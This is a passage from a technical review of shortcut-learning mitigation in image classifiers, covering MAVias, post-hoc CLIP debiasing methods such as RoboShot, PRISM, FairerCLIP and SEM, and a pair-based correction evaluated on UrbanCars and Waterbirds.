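The method can remove several concepts at once, and on Waterbirds it flags about four on average. These include dense vegetation, autumn leaves, open water and coastlines, all aspects of the background. Every dataset tested has only one labelled spurious attribute, so the results don't show whether the method can suppress two different shortcuts without increasing reliance on one of them.

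The bias score could also miss both shortcuts on data like UrbanCars. The gradient step can only add a concept to an image that lacks it. Suppose a concept is present exactly when the background is usual for the class. Its score then cannot exceed the share of errors in which the background is uncommon, and the same holds for the object. The accuracies of a standard classifier on UrbanCars give these upper limits:

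| Audit set | Limit for the background | Limit for the object |
|---|---|---|
| same cue frequencies as in training | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| all four kinds of image equally common | 0.86 | 0.82 |

With an ordinary held-out set, neither shortcut could reach the threshold of 0.55, because each accounts for only some of the errors. A lower threshold might help but would flag more genuine features as shortcuts. With a balanced audit set, most errors come from images in which both cues are misleading, so both shortcuts could reach it. But to collect a balanced set, someone must find images with rare combinations of cues, which requires already suspecting what the cues are.

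## Can image tags and a language model name the shortcuts?

MAVias ("mitigate any visual bias") looks for shortcuts in the training images, while the methods in the previous section look for them in the classifier's errors. Sarridis uses a pretrained model to list what is visible in each image and a language model to pick out the items that define the class. Everything else on the list counts as a potential shortcut, whether or not the classifier relies on it. Nobody has to label the images or name a cue in advance.

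### From images to tags

The first model, RAM, describes an image with short tags from a vocabulary of more than 4,000. For one UrbanCars image it returns fourteen: car, path, forest, hydrant, lush, park, red, road, sedan, silver, SUV, tree, white and wood.

The language model, GPT-4o, then receives the class name and a list of tags. It is instructed to treat physical parts, defining features and typical behaviour as relevant, and backgrounds, lighting, textures and other objects as irrelevant. For example, "wing" and "buzz" are relevant to the class "bee", but "flower" is not. The tags are sent in batches of 100 because Sarridis found that the model could miss some in longer lists. A vocabulary of 4,000 tags therefore takes about 40 queries per class, regardless of how many shortcuts the data contain.

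GPT-4o returns only the relevant tags, and the method treats all others as irrelevant. If GPT-4o omits a relevant tag, the method counts that tag as a potential shortcut. In the example, "car", "sedan" and "SUV" are relevant, and the other eleven tags are not.

Some other methods use a language model to guess likely cues from the class names alone, whereas MAVias considers only cues that its tagger has detected in the images.

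### From tags to class scores

The irrelevant tags go into a single phrase, "a photo of path, forest, hydrant, ...", which the text encoder of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, turns into a vector $e$. An auxiliary model $g$, consisting of one dense layer, converts $e$ into a vector as long as the image's features $h$. The same last layer scores both vectors:

$$z_{\text{main}}=Wh+c,\qquad z_{\text{tag}}=W\,g(e)+c .$$

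During training, the prediction uses the sum of the two. The feature extractor, the last layer and $g$ all train together to minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}(z_{\text{main}}+z_{\text{tag}},\,y)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\big(\lVert z_{\text{main}}\rVert-\lambda\lVert z_{\text{tag}}\rVert\big)^2,$$

where CE is the usual cross-entropy loss. On UrbanCars, $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.4$. After training, the classifier uses $z_{\text{main}}$ alone, so new images need no tags.

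The sum works much as it does in BAdd, but BAdd needs a vector for each labelled attribute. MAVias has one vector per image for all the tags together, so the size of $g$ doesn't depend on the number of shortcuts.

Sarridis justifies the sum with a result from the Bias Balance work. If $z_{\text{tag}}$ gives the log-probability of each class given the tags, then $z_{\text{main}}$ learns to classify as if the tags were uninformative about the class. For an UrbanCars image with the usual background and object, the odds of the correct class given those two cues are 361 to 1, so $g$ should produce a difference of about 5.9 between the class scores. The argument fails if $g$ learns too slowly and the extractor picks up the shortcuts first. The second part of the loss, the *alignment term*, is meant to prevent this.

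### One image from tags to gradient

Suppose the car in the example is urban, so the forest is misleading and the hydrant is helpful. Several tags describe the forest and only one names the hydrant, so $g$ might lean towards "country". The first row of the table gives invented scores for this case. The last two columns show how strongly each part of the loss pushes the main model's score for "urban" up or down (the negative gradient).

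| Image and state of training | $z_{\text{main}}$ (urban, country) | $z_{\text{tag}}$ (urban, country) | Probability of "urban" | Push from the classification loss | Push from the alignment term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forest and hydrant | 0.5, -0.5 | -1, 1 | 27% | +0.731 | -0.001 |
| alley and hydrant | 0.5, -0.5 | 3, -3 | 99.9% | +0.001 | +0.007 |
| alley and hydrant, but the main model learned the cues first | 3, -3 | 0.5, -0.5 | 99.9% | +0.001 | -0.028 |

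In the first row, the summed scores are -0.5 and 0.5, which gives "urban" a probability of $1/(1+e)=0.27$. The push is therefore $1-0.27=0.73$. The tags don't predict the label, so the main model has to find something else in the image that does, such as the car body. In the second row, the tags already predict the label, so the main model learns almost nothing from the image.

The third row shows why the alignment term is needed. The main model has already learned the alley and the hydrant, and its prediction is right, so the classification loss does little to transfer the credit to $g$. The alignment term penalises a main score that is large compared with the tag score. Although the term is weak, its gradient here is about 30 times as large as that of the classification loss, and it lowers the main score.

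Its target makes less sense for images in which both cues mislead. For these images, $z_{\text{tag}}$ favours the wrong class, and a main score only 0.4 times as large could never outweigh it. The classification loss has to override that target, which is a good reason to keep $\alpha$ small.

### What the auxiliary model learns

Sarridis tested what $g$ predicts from the tags alone on UrbanCars. It classified 98.42% of images correctly when the background and the object both agreed with the class, and 0% when both conflicted with it. A model given only these two cues would do almost the same, so the tags evidently capture both. $g$ may still use some information about the car, because two strong cues could hide a weaker signal.

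The main model's scores also change as intended. Under standard training, the score for "urban" on training images of urban cars rises from about 4 to about 7 as more cues agree with the class. With MAVias, the main model's score falls instead.

### Results on UrbanCars

MAVias reaches 92.8% in-distribution accuracy, with a background gap of -4.1 points, an object gap of -2.4 and a joint gap of -6.7. The background and object gaps are both much narrower than under standard training, so there is no whac-a-mole effect. The table compares MAVias with earlier methods according to what each one receives.

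| Method | Information beyond images and class labels | In-distribution accuracy | Joint gap | Accuracy, both cues uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | none for training | 95.9 | -40.1 | 55.8 |
| Sebra | shortcut labels for validation | 92.5 | -17.3 | 75.2 |
| MAVias | tagger, language model, text encoder | 92.8 | -6.7 | 86.1 |
| group DRO | labels for both cues | 91.6 | -16.4 | 75.2 |
| BAdd | labels for both cues | 91.0 | -3.9 | 87.1 |
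| last-layer ensemble | both cues named, outlines of cars and objects, validation labels | 96.7 | -5.9 | 90.8 |

(The last column is the sum of in-distribution accuracy and the joint gap.)

On images with two uncommon cues, MAVias does much better than the other methods that train without shortcut labels or named shortcuts. It scores one point below BAdd, a difference well within the error of a small test set. MAVias's in-distribution accuracy is 4.4 points lower than LfF's and 5.2 points lower than DebiAN's, though Sarridis calls it only marginally lower.

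MAVias, JTT and LfF all train without shortcut labels, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But MAVias also uses three large pretrained models, and its tagger recognises forests and hydrants because it learned from millions of images with descriptions from people and other models. UrbanCars suits MAVias well because both of its shortcuts are everyday things with common names.

Users also have to choose $\lambda$. Sarridis found that values near 0.5 work best, with lower values for extremely biased data and higher values for less biased data, so users need some idea of how biased their data are.

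### Groups made from the tags

The published paper adds a second kind of test for biases that nobody has defined. Sarridis first selects the irrelevant tags whose images a standard classifier labels with above-average accuracy, then splits each class into images with and without these tags. The worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these groups.

| Dataset | LfF | JTT | Spectral decoupling | DebiAN | MAVias |
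|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 14.7 | 31.5 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 66.7 |
| Waterbirds | 30.0 | 64.7 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 75.4 |
| UrbanCars | 34.6 | 69.0 | 40.4 | 33.2 | 84.4 |

(Spectral decoupling penalises large class scores and makes no attempt to find out what the shortcuts are.)

The margins are large, but the CelebA and Waterbirds rows rest on very few images, so the UrbanCars row is better evidence. For every method on CelebA except JTT, the mean and standard deviation are exactly what five runs on a group of 15 images can produce. With that few images, an accuracy of 66.7% has a standard error of 12 points. On Waterbirds, the figures for LfF, spectral decoupling and DebiAN fit a group of eight images.

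The test also favours MAVias because the groups come from the same tags that MAVias uses in training. If the tagger misses a shortcut, the evaluation misses it too.

### Waterbirds and CelebA with known groups

On the conventional Waterbirds groups, MAVias reaches 93.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 86.7% for JTT and 92.9% for both BAdd and last-layer retraining. MAVias does at least as well as the latter two without using shortcut labels, which they both need, although this test has only one shortcut to remove.

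In the conventional CelebA test, hair colour and gender agree in 90% of the training images. MAVias classifies 87.1% of the bias-conflicting images correctly, compared with 81.2% for LfF and 84.9% for FLAC-B, which discourages features that resemble those of a standard-trained classifier. The best method that uses shortcut labels reaches 88.7%. According to the supplement, the task was to recognise gender, with blond hair as the spurious attribute, but the main text of the published paper reverses these roles. The difference matters because the language model can more easily dismiss a tag such as "tie" or "lipstick" as irrelevant to hair colour than to gender.

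### ImageNet-9

The largest test uses ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. The photographs have no artificially added shortcuts. Seven test sets show how much a classifier depends on the background.

| Test images | Standard training | JTT | Spectral decoupling | MAVias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 97.7 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 96.9 |
| background from a random class | 85.1 | 86.2 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
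| background from the next class | 82.7 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| object only, on black | 93.1 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| object cut out along its outline | 64.2 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 53.0 |
| background only, black box over the object | 35.2 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 21.8 |
| background only, box filled in | 44.7 | 36.6 | 40.8 | 32.5 |

(In the last three rows the object is missing, and a lower figure means that the classifier gets less from the rest of the image.)

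The paper's introduction claims gains of 5.24 to 10.21 points over competing approaches, the lower figure being the lead over DebiAN on backgrounds from the next class. Spectral decoupling, which Sarridis added to the published table, comes within 0.7 points of MAVias on both tests with misleading backgrounds, a gap about the size of its standard deviation over training runs. Spectral decoupling is also more accurate on ordinary images. The tags therefore add little here if the aim is only to classify objects correctly against unusual backgrounds.

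They do make the classifier less able to guess the class from the background. MAVias scores 8 to 10 points lower than spectral decoupling on the three tests whose images contain no object. It may suppress backgrounds more than is needed for the mixed images, or these tests may measure reliance on cues that seldom change the answer when the object is present.

Another comparison groups the original test images by their tags. Standard training gets 98.6% accuracy on images with tags associated with high accuracy and 90.9% on the rest. MAVias gets 97.3% and 94.1%, reducing the gap from 7.7 to 3.2 points.

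### Which parts matter?

The ablations use Waterbirds, with its single shortcut, so they don't show which parts are needed to handle several cues.

| Change | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full method, with GPT-4o and CLIP | 93.7 ± 0.4 | 94.5 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) as language model | 93.6 ± 0.6 | 94.4 ± 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 93.5 ± 0.6 | 94.5 ± 0.6 |
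| Mistral Small (22 billion) | 92.9 ± 0.4 | 94.9 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 91.9 ± 2.4 | 94.4 ± 0.5 |
| SigLIP as text encoder | 92.7 ± 1.2 | 93.5 ± 1.0 |
| BERT as text encoder | 91.7 ± 1.3 | 92.8 ± 1.0 |
| one vector per tag, then averaged | 93.0 ± 0.2 | 93.6 ± 0.2 |
| no alignment term | 89.4 ± 1.6 | 95.2 ± 0.4 |

The alignment term matters most. Removing it lowers worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points and raises average accuracy slightly, as expected if the main model keeps some of the shortcut.

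The choice of language model hardly matters, and small models that run on a developer's own computer do nearly as well as GPT-4o. But it is easy to tell that a bamboo forest is not part of a bird, and the models could differ more on a task with less obvious boundaries. The method scores two points lower with BERT, which was trained only on text, than with CLIP, so it works even when the encoder hasn't been trained on images.

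Averaging one vector per tag lowers the score on Waterbirds by less than a point, but the drop could be larger when only a combination of cues predicts the label. If $g$ is linear, each tag in an average contributes separately, so the average cannot represent the XOR shortcut described earlier. Encoding all the tags in one phrase allows the text encoder to represent the combination but doesn't guarantee that it will.

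### Relevant tags judged irrelevant

The lists of irrelevant tags that Sarridis publishes contain some clear mistakes. They include "goose" for waterbirds; "blue jay" for landbirds; "headlight", "hood" and "door" for urban cars; and "minibus" and "wagon" for country cars.

Some of these mistakes are more harmful than others. The headlights tag barely helps $g$ predict the class, since sedans and trucks both have headlights. "Minibus" can help more because the country class contains vans. If $g$ can predict "country" from that word, the main model may learn less about what a minibus looks like, and $g$ is discarded after training. The harm should also depend on how often the tag appears. The high accuracy on Waterbirds suggests that a few mistakes of this kind are tolerable.

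The filter can also leak the label, because it screens the tags separately for each class. If the language model labeled "hood" irrelevant to urban cars but relevant to country cars, the word would reach $g$ only for urban cars, and $g$ could predict the class from it even if hoods were equally common in both. The main model would then learn less from those images, including the rare ones in which both real cues mislead. On UrbanCars, $g$ has 0% accuracy on such images, so any leak there is too weak to outweigh the two cues.

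Comparing language models tests the effect of mislabeled tags only indirectly, since the models may make few mistakes or mislabel the same tags. A more direct test would move a known share of relevant tags to the irrelevant list and measure how much accuracy drops.

### Cues without a tag

A vocabulary of 4,000 words covers most objects and scenes, but a tag records only that something is present. The tags "red", "silver" and "white" in the example don't show whether the car or the hydrant is red. The tags also don't include an object's position or size, which are two of the seven spurious attributes in Biased MNIST.

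Other cues are hard to see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 pretrained networks record how an image was made. They saved each training image at one of six levels of JPEG compression and trained a linear classifier to recognise the level from the frozen features. Accuracy could exceed 80% with networks trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, compared with 17% by chance. Features from these networks could also reveal how much an image had been sharpened or resized.

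Traces of the camera were weaker but still detectable. Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each photograph so that its content would reveal little about the camera. Using only the remaining border, the features of every caption-trained network identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and those of some networks more than 30%, compared with 11% expected by chance among nine manufacturers.

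Such traces can change which class a network predicts. In another experiment, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest neighbours in feature space. They varied whether the images processed in the same way as the test image came from the right class or the wrong ones. This choice could raise or lower accuracy considerably. The researchers created these correlations artificially, but similar ones could arise if, for example, the photographs of one class all came from the same website.

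MAVias has no obvious way to deal with this kind of shortcut. Two copies of a photograph with slightly different compression should get the same tags, so $g$ can't predict the class from the difference and the main model can still learn it. The same applies to a scanner artefact that distinguishes one hospital's X-rays from another's. A faint watermark is a borderline case, since a general tag for writing might be enough if the tagger detects the characters. ImageNet-W would be a natural test, because the seven ImageNet-9 test sets alter only backgrounds and objects.

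An untagged shortcut may do more damage once MAVias has removed the others, because a helpful background or object can no longer outweigh it.

Sarridis says the method mainly requires a tagger with a comprehensive vocabulary and a language model suited to the data. Both requirements are hard to meet for medical images, because general taggers may lack words for the features that distinguish scans, and hospitals may not be allowed to send descriptions of patients' images to a cloud language model.

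## Can a pretrained model's features be corrected without retraining it?

MAVias trains the feature extractor along with the rest of the classifier. This takes a lot of compute for a model as large as CLIP, and it is impossible for someone who can only buy the model's output through an online service. *Post-hoc debiasing* leaves the pretrained model unchanged and corrects the feature vectors it produces.

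Developers can classify images with these vectors in two ways. The first, the *cosine rule*, uses CLIP's text encoder to turn a short *prompt* for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", into a vector. It then assigns the image to the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's own, and needs no training images. The second fits a linear last layer on the vectors of labelled images. A correction that helps one method can harm the other.

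### Removing directions named by a language model

RoboShot, which Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, starts by asking a language model for the spurious differences between the classes. For waterbirds and landbirds, the answer might be "water background" and "land background". The difference between the vectors for these two phrases gives a direction $v$, and RoboShot removes the part of each image vector $x$ that lies along it:

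$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{\langle x,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}\,v .$$

It then asks for the true differences, such as the shape of the beak, and doubles the part of $x$ along those directions.

Adila and colleagues work through an example with an image of a landbird over water. The image's vector is 0.7 "water" plus 0.3 "landbird". The waterbird class has the vector 0.4 "water" minus 0.6 "landbird", and the landbird class has the opposite vector. The image scores 0.1 for waterbird and -0.1 for landbird, so CLIP misclassifies it as a waterbird. In the example, the language model's estimate of the "water" direction is slightly inaccurate, at 0.9 "water" plus 0.1 "landbird". Removing this direction from the image's vector still leaves -0.02 "water" plus 0.22 "landbird". The scores become -0.14 for waterbird and 0.14 for landbird, so CLIP classifies the image correctly.

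When the language model names several differences, RoboShot first converts them into directions at right angles to each other. Without this step, removing a second direction that overlaps with the first would put back part of the first. Adila and colleagues' theory of the method also assumes that the underlying concepts are at right angles.

Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, propose two methods that also rely on a language model. The simpler one, PRISM-mini, puts the text vectors of all the suggested attributes into the columns of a matrix $A$ and applies

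$$P=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

to the image and class vectors. This removes everything that any combination of the columns can express, so it handles several attributes in one step.

The full method, PRISM, learns $P$ from sentences. The language model writes descriptions that combine every class $y$ with every attribute value $a$, such as a waterbird in a forest. With $z_{a,y}$ for the projected vector of a description, the loss adds two averages over pairs of descriptions:

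$$\operatorname*{mean}_{y,\;a\neq a'}\big(1-\langle z_{a,y},z_{a',y}\rangle\big)+\operatorname*{mean}_{a,\;y\neq y'}\max\big(0,\ \langle z_{a,y},z_{a,y'}\rangle-m\big).$$

The first term pulls together waterbirds in forests and waterbirds on lakes. The second pushes apart waterbirds and landbirds on the same lake until their similarity falls to $m$. Setting $m$ to 0.6 worked best.

PRISM raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.4% to 84.2%, and PRISM-mini raised it to 69.5%. The choice of language model matters much more for PRISM than it did for MAVias. On CelebA, PRISM reached 84.0% with GPT-4o. With two of the five language models tested, it reached only 58.9% and 68.3%, below uncorrected CLIP's 72.8%.

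Both methods learn the correction from text and apply it to images, so they rely on a shortcut being similar in both. As evidence that it is, Molahasani and colleagues compare accuracy on written descriptions of birds with accuracy on photographs. This evidence is weak because the lowest group accuracies, though similar (33.1% for descriptions and 38.3% for photographs), come from different groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy on descriptions, CLIP classifies 87.6% of the photographs correctly.

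### Naming the attribute, or naming nothing

For FairerCLIP, the user names the attribute. Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, look for new image vectors $Z_I$ and text vectors $Z_T$ that maximise

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,S)+\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T),$$

where $Y$ is the class and $S$ the attribute. $\mathrm{Dep}$ measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other and is zero only when they are independent. It also detects curved relationships, which a projection would miss. The last term keeps images and texts comparable. If the training images have no attribute labels, CLIP guesses $S$ from prompts that name its possible values. Dehdashtian and colleagues still assume attribute labels on the validation images, and their results cover one attribute at a time.

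Work on social bias has done more to handle several attributes at once. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) projects out a whole subspace and is designed to support more than one attribute. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) allows the attribute to be an intersection, such as gender and skin tone together. Each combination is then a separate group, so the number of groups multiplies with each added attribute, as it did for group DRO.

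One variant of SEM needs no attribute name. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a text vector as a long list of features of which only a few are active. In CLIP's own vectors, information about a person's profession is mixed up with gender and race, and the sparse features separate them better. For each feature $j$ of a class name, the method computes the share $s_j$ of neutral captions on which the feature is less active. It then replaces the activation $h_j$ with

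$$s_j^2\,h_j+(1-s_j^2)\,m_j,$$

where $m_j$ is a typical activation for the neutral captions. A feature that is more active than on 90% of the captions keeps 81% of its own value, while one in the middle keeps 25%. The method corrects only the text vectors and leaves the image vectors unchanged.

### Two shortcuts at once

Most experiments on these methods involve only one shortcut. Mertia and colleagues reran the methods on UrbanCars, which has two, using frozen image vectors from a large version of CLIP. They measured accuracy for each of the two car classes on images where both cues are uncommon, and reported the lower figure, which is based on about 62 images.

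| Method | Source of the attribute | Both cues uncommon, cosine rule | Both cues uncommon, linear classifier | All test images, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | none | 0.00 | 38.71 | 83.87 |
| RoboShot | language model | 0.00 | 8.06 | 72.40 |
| PRISM | language model | 1.61 | 3.23 | 61.49 |
| PRISM-mini | language model | 6.45 | 11.29 | 73.79 |
| FairerCLIP | user | 58.06 | 8.06 | 50.81 |
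| SEM without attribute names | none | 61.29 | 38.71 | 83.87 |
| PRISM | true attributes supplied | 30.65 | 17.74 | 67.94 |
| PRISM-mini | true attributes supplied | 9.68 | 20.97 | 76.61 |

(The main tables of Mertia and colleagues give 81.18% for the uncorrected classifier on all test images, and their supplement gives 83.87%. Only the second figure fits the gap they state in the text. SEM has the same linear results as no correction because it doesn't change the image vectors.)

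With a linear classifier, every method that alters the image vectors gives lower accuracy on the hardest group than no correction does. Average accuracy across all the test images falls too, so there is no tradeoff between the two.

Under the cosine rule, uncorrected CLIP classifies 50% of all test images correctly, no better than guessing, possibly because the categories "urban car" and "country car" were made up for this dataset and convey little about sedans and vans. SEM changes only the class vectors, not the image vectors, and raises accuracy on the hardest group from zero to 61.29%, so much of the failure under this rule must come from the prompts. FairerCLIP also does well under this rule, and both methods beat the uncorrected linear classifier. The claim that post-hoc methods do worse than no correction on UrbanCars therefore holds for the three that use a language model, but not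 for every post-hoc method under both rules.

FairerCLIP's drop from 58.06% to 8.06% shows how much the final classifier matters. Its linear classifier scores 50.81% overall, but its worst score is 9.68% when the background is uncommon and 41.94% when the object is uncommon. A classifier that relied only on the background would produce almost the same pattern, because the test set has equal numbers of images from all eight groups. Mertia and colleagues fitted the linear classifier on the original training images. As with BAdd, this rewards using any trace of the background left in the vectors.

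### Supplying the true attributes

The language model may have suggested the wrong attributes. To test this, Mertia and colleagues replaced its suggestions with expert-written descriptions. PRISM received sentences for all eight combinations of class, background and object, including one with an urban car on a farm lane beside a cow. PRISM-mini received only the possible backgrounds and objects.

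With the true attributes and a linear classifier, PRISM classified 11 of the 62 images correctly, up from 2, and PRISM-mini classified 13, up from 7. The uncorrected classifier got 24 right. Wrong suggestions were therefore part of the problem, but even with correct ones, neither method was worth using here.

Mertia and colleagues argue that a language model could not have guessed the second cue, because the co-occurring object is an artifact of how the collages were made. But they do not report what the model suggested, and a fireplug near a city car is a fairly natural idea. MAVias avoids such guesses by taking its tags from the images.

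### What overlapping directions can explain

To explain why the true attributes were not enough, Mertia and colleagues point to the overlap mentioned earlier, the cosine similarity of 0.58 between CLIP's background and object directions. (They derived both directions from the prompts, leaving out the part that belongs to the class.) If $b$ and $o$ are these directions, each of length one, then removing $b$ changes $o$ into

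$$o-0.58\,b,\qquad\text{with length }\sqrt{1-0.58^2}\approx 0.81 .$$

Removing only the background leaves 81% of the object direction, and a linear classifier can make up for the loss by giving what remains 1.23 times the weight.

Reliance on such leftovers cannot be the whole explanation. PRISM-mini removes the span of all the attribute vectors at once, so when these include both cues, nothing of $b$ or $o$ remains, however much the two overlap. Yet PRISM-mini with the true attributes still gets only 20.97%.

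The results also don't show the usual whac-a-mole pattern. Mertia and colleagues report the worst accuracy for an uncommon background and for an uncommon object, but both figures include images where both are uncommon. If the same car class is worst throughout, subtracting those images leaves the following counts out of 62.

| Linear classifier | Only background uncommon | Only object uncommon | Both uncommon |
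|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 61 | 57 | 24 |
| PRISM, true attributes | 50 | 45 | 11 |
| PRISM-mini, true attributes | 57 | 58 | 13 |

PRISM does worse on all three kinds of image. A loss of information about the car would explain this better than a shift from one cue to the other.

Removing attribute directions can indeed remove class information. Let $c$ be the direction that separates the classes, with length one, and let $g=(\langle c,b\rangle,\langle c,o\rangle)$ hold its cosine similarities with the two cues. Removing both cues takes away the following share of its squared length:

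$$g^\top\begin{pmatrix}1&0.58\\0.58&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}g .$$

If both similarities were 0.5, for illustration, removing the background alone would lose 25% and removing both would lose 32%. The actual loss could be larger because PRISM-mini removes a direction for each listed value of an attribute. Overlap is likely in UrbanCars because words such as "urban" and "country" describe both the classes and the cues.

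Neither explanation covers why PRISM-mini with the true attributes gets 76.61% overall but only 20.97% in the hardest group. If the corrected vectors contained no trace of the two cues, a classifier would do about equally well in all groups of the same class, so PRISM-mini's classifier still uses the cues. Directions derived from text apparently capture only part of the information about backgrounds and objects in the image vectors.

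Mertia and colleagues tested whether the attributes were named correctly and measured the overlap. They did not test whether the classifier shifts to the leftover part of a cue, or how much class information the projections destroy. Fitting the last layer on corrected vectors from a held-out set with groups of equal size would help separate these two problems. High accuracy in every group would mean the class information had survived and the leftover cues had caused the classifier's earlier errors.

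### Pushing apart similar images from different classes

Mertia and colleagues propose a correction that uses neither text nor attribute labels and is based on how close images are in CLIP's feature space. In UrbanCars, a difference in background lowers the similarity between two images almost as much as a difference in class. Pairs with the same class and the same kind of background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630, which falls to 0.589 when only the background differs and 0.584 when only the class differs.

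If two images from different classes lie very close together, they probably share a cue. The table compares all 16 million cross-class pairs in the training set with the 986 most similar ones, which the method selects.

| The two images share | All cross-class pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| neither cue | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| only the background | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| only the object | 8.6% | 12.1% |
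| both cues | 0.9% | 47.6% |

Of the selected pairs, 94.8% share at least one cue, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. Among the selected pairs, 83% share the background and 60% share the object, so both cues are well represented. JTT's errors after one epoch, by contrast, mostly reflected the background.

The pairs also make better use of rare images than subsampling does. Each of the ten country cars with two uncommon cues can form a pair with any of the 3,610 urban cars that have the same background and object. Only half of all pairs that share both cues include an image with two uncommon cues. The other half match images with one uncommon cue each, such as a sedan and a van that are both in an alley beside a cow. The cow is uncommon for the sedan, and the alley is uncommon for the van.

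The method trains a single matrix $W$. Let $x_i$ be the frozen vector of image $i$, scaled to length one, and let

$$z_i=\frac{Wx_i}{\lVert Wx_i\rVert},\qquad s_{ij}=\langle z_i,z_j\rangle .$$

The set $\mathcal P$ contains the cross-class pairs whose original similarity is above a threshold $\tau_{\text{push}}$. The set $\mathcal Q$ contains same-class pairs with an original similarity below $\tau_{\text{pull}}$, sampled so that the two sets are about equally large. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

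$$L_{\text{push}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\max(0,\ s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}}),\qquad
L_{\text{pull}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\max(0,\ m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij}).$$

The margins $m_{\text{push}}$ and $m_{\text{pull}}$ determine when a pair has moved far enough. With $m_{\text{push}}=0.6$, a cross-class pair with similarity 0.9 would add 0.3 to the sum, and one with similarity 0.6 would add nothing. The push loss weakens features that make a sedan and a van look alike, such as an alley in the background of both images. The pull loss brings together images of the same class that look different, some because they have different backgrounds or co-occurring objects.

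$W$ has about 590,000 entries and starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the vectors unchanged. After learning $W$, Mertia and colleagues keep it fixed and fit a linear classifier on the corrected vectors of the training images.

### Results and ablation

The corrected vectors give 81.18% accuracy on the hardest UrbanCars group, averaged over three runs, and 90.59% on the whole test set. Accuracy on the hardest group is 42 points higher than the uncorrected classifier's and 20 points higher than that of SEM, the best competitor under either rule. The group has only 62 images, but these differences are too large to be due to chance.

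Mertia and colleagues report the same 81.18% accuracy under the cosine rule, but this figure is less reliable. A single run in their supplement gives 66.13%, and another, with unequal class sizes, gives 87.10%. In the corresponding runs with a linear classifier, accuracy stays between 80.60% and 83.87%.

Applying the linear map $W$ and then a linear classifier is nearly equivalent to applying a single linear classifier to the original vectors. The two differ slightly when the classifier has a constant term, because of the rescaling to length one. $W$ therefore adds almost no information and makes almost no new decision boundaries possible, but it changes which boundary the training finds. CLIP's frozen vectors must already have contained enough information about the car to classify about 80% of the hardest images. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result for birds by retraining only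 the last layer.

The ablation gives the accuracy on the hardest group for each version of the loss.

| Loss | With margins | Without margins |
|---|---|---|
| push only | 48.39 | 58.06 |
| pull only | 6.45 | 61.29 |
| push and pull | 83.87 | 79.03 |

(Without any correction the figure is 38.71. The full method differs from the 81.18% above because these figures appear to come from single runs.)

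The full result requires both losses, but the margins add only three images out of 62, which could be chance. Pulling alone, without margins, achieves exactly half of the total gain, even though it uses none of the similar cross-class pairs that motivate the method. Mertia and colleagues don't report a run that pushes apart randomly chosen cross-class pairs. Such a run would show whether it matters that the selected pairs share a cue.

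### How far can the result be trusted?

The work is a preprint, and its figures for the competing methods come from its own reruns. According to the preprint, each method was tuned and the figures are for its best configuration. The rerun of FairerCLIP on Waterbirds reaches 77.41%, close to the 78.1% that Dehdashtian and colleagues published. The rerun of PRISM reaches 67.91%, whereas Molahasani and colleagues reported 84.2% with a slightly different version of CLIP. The pair-based map reaches 81.95% under the same rule, well above the PRISM rerun but below the published PRISM result.

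The comparison omits a closely related method. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) also train a small correction on frozen vectors, using a two-layer network. Training pulls images that CLIP misclassifies towards correctly classified images of the same class and pushes them away from their nearest neighbours in other classes. This reaches 86.9% on Waterbirds. The newer method has the advantage of not using text, so it also works with networks trained on images alone. But separating close neighbours from different classes isn't a new idea, and running Zhang and Ré's method on UrbanCars would show whether the newer method's single linear map improves on it.

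It is also unclear whether the method works without any shortcut labels. Mertia and colleagues use held-out validation images to choose the two thresholds and two margins for each dataset. They state that no method receives attribute labels for individual images, but they don't say whether they chose these settings by worst-group accuracy, which would require such labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, subsampling scored about ten points lower. The map, however, gives results within a few points of the best across a broad range of values around the selected thresholds.

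Images from different classes can also be close because they share legitimate features. The most similar pairs in UrbanCars probably also show similar cars, such as a hatchback and a small van of the same colour from the same angle. This does little harm with two classes, since a feature that both share can't help to tell them apart, but it could do harm with more. For example, wheels distinguish cars and trucks from horses, and pushing cars away from trucks could weaken that feature. The only test with more than two classes used BAR, the dataset of six actions, where accuracy on all images rose slightly, from 96.1% to 97.5%.

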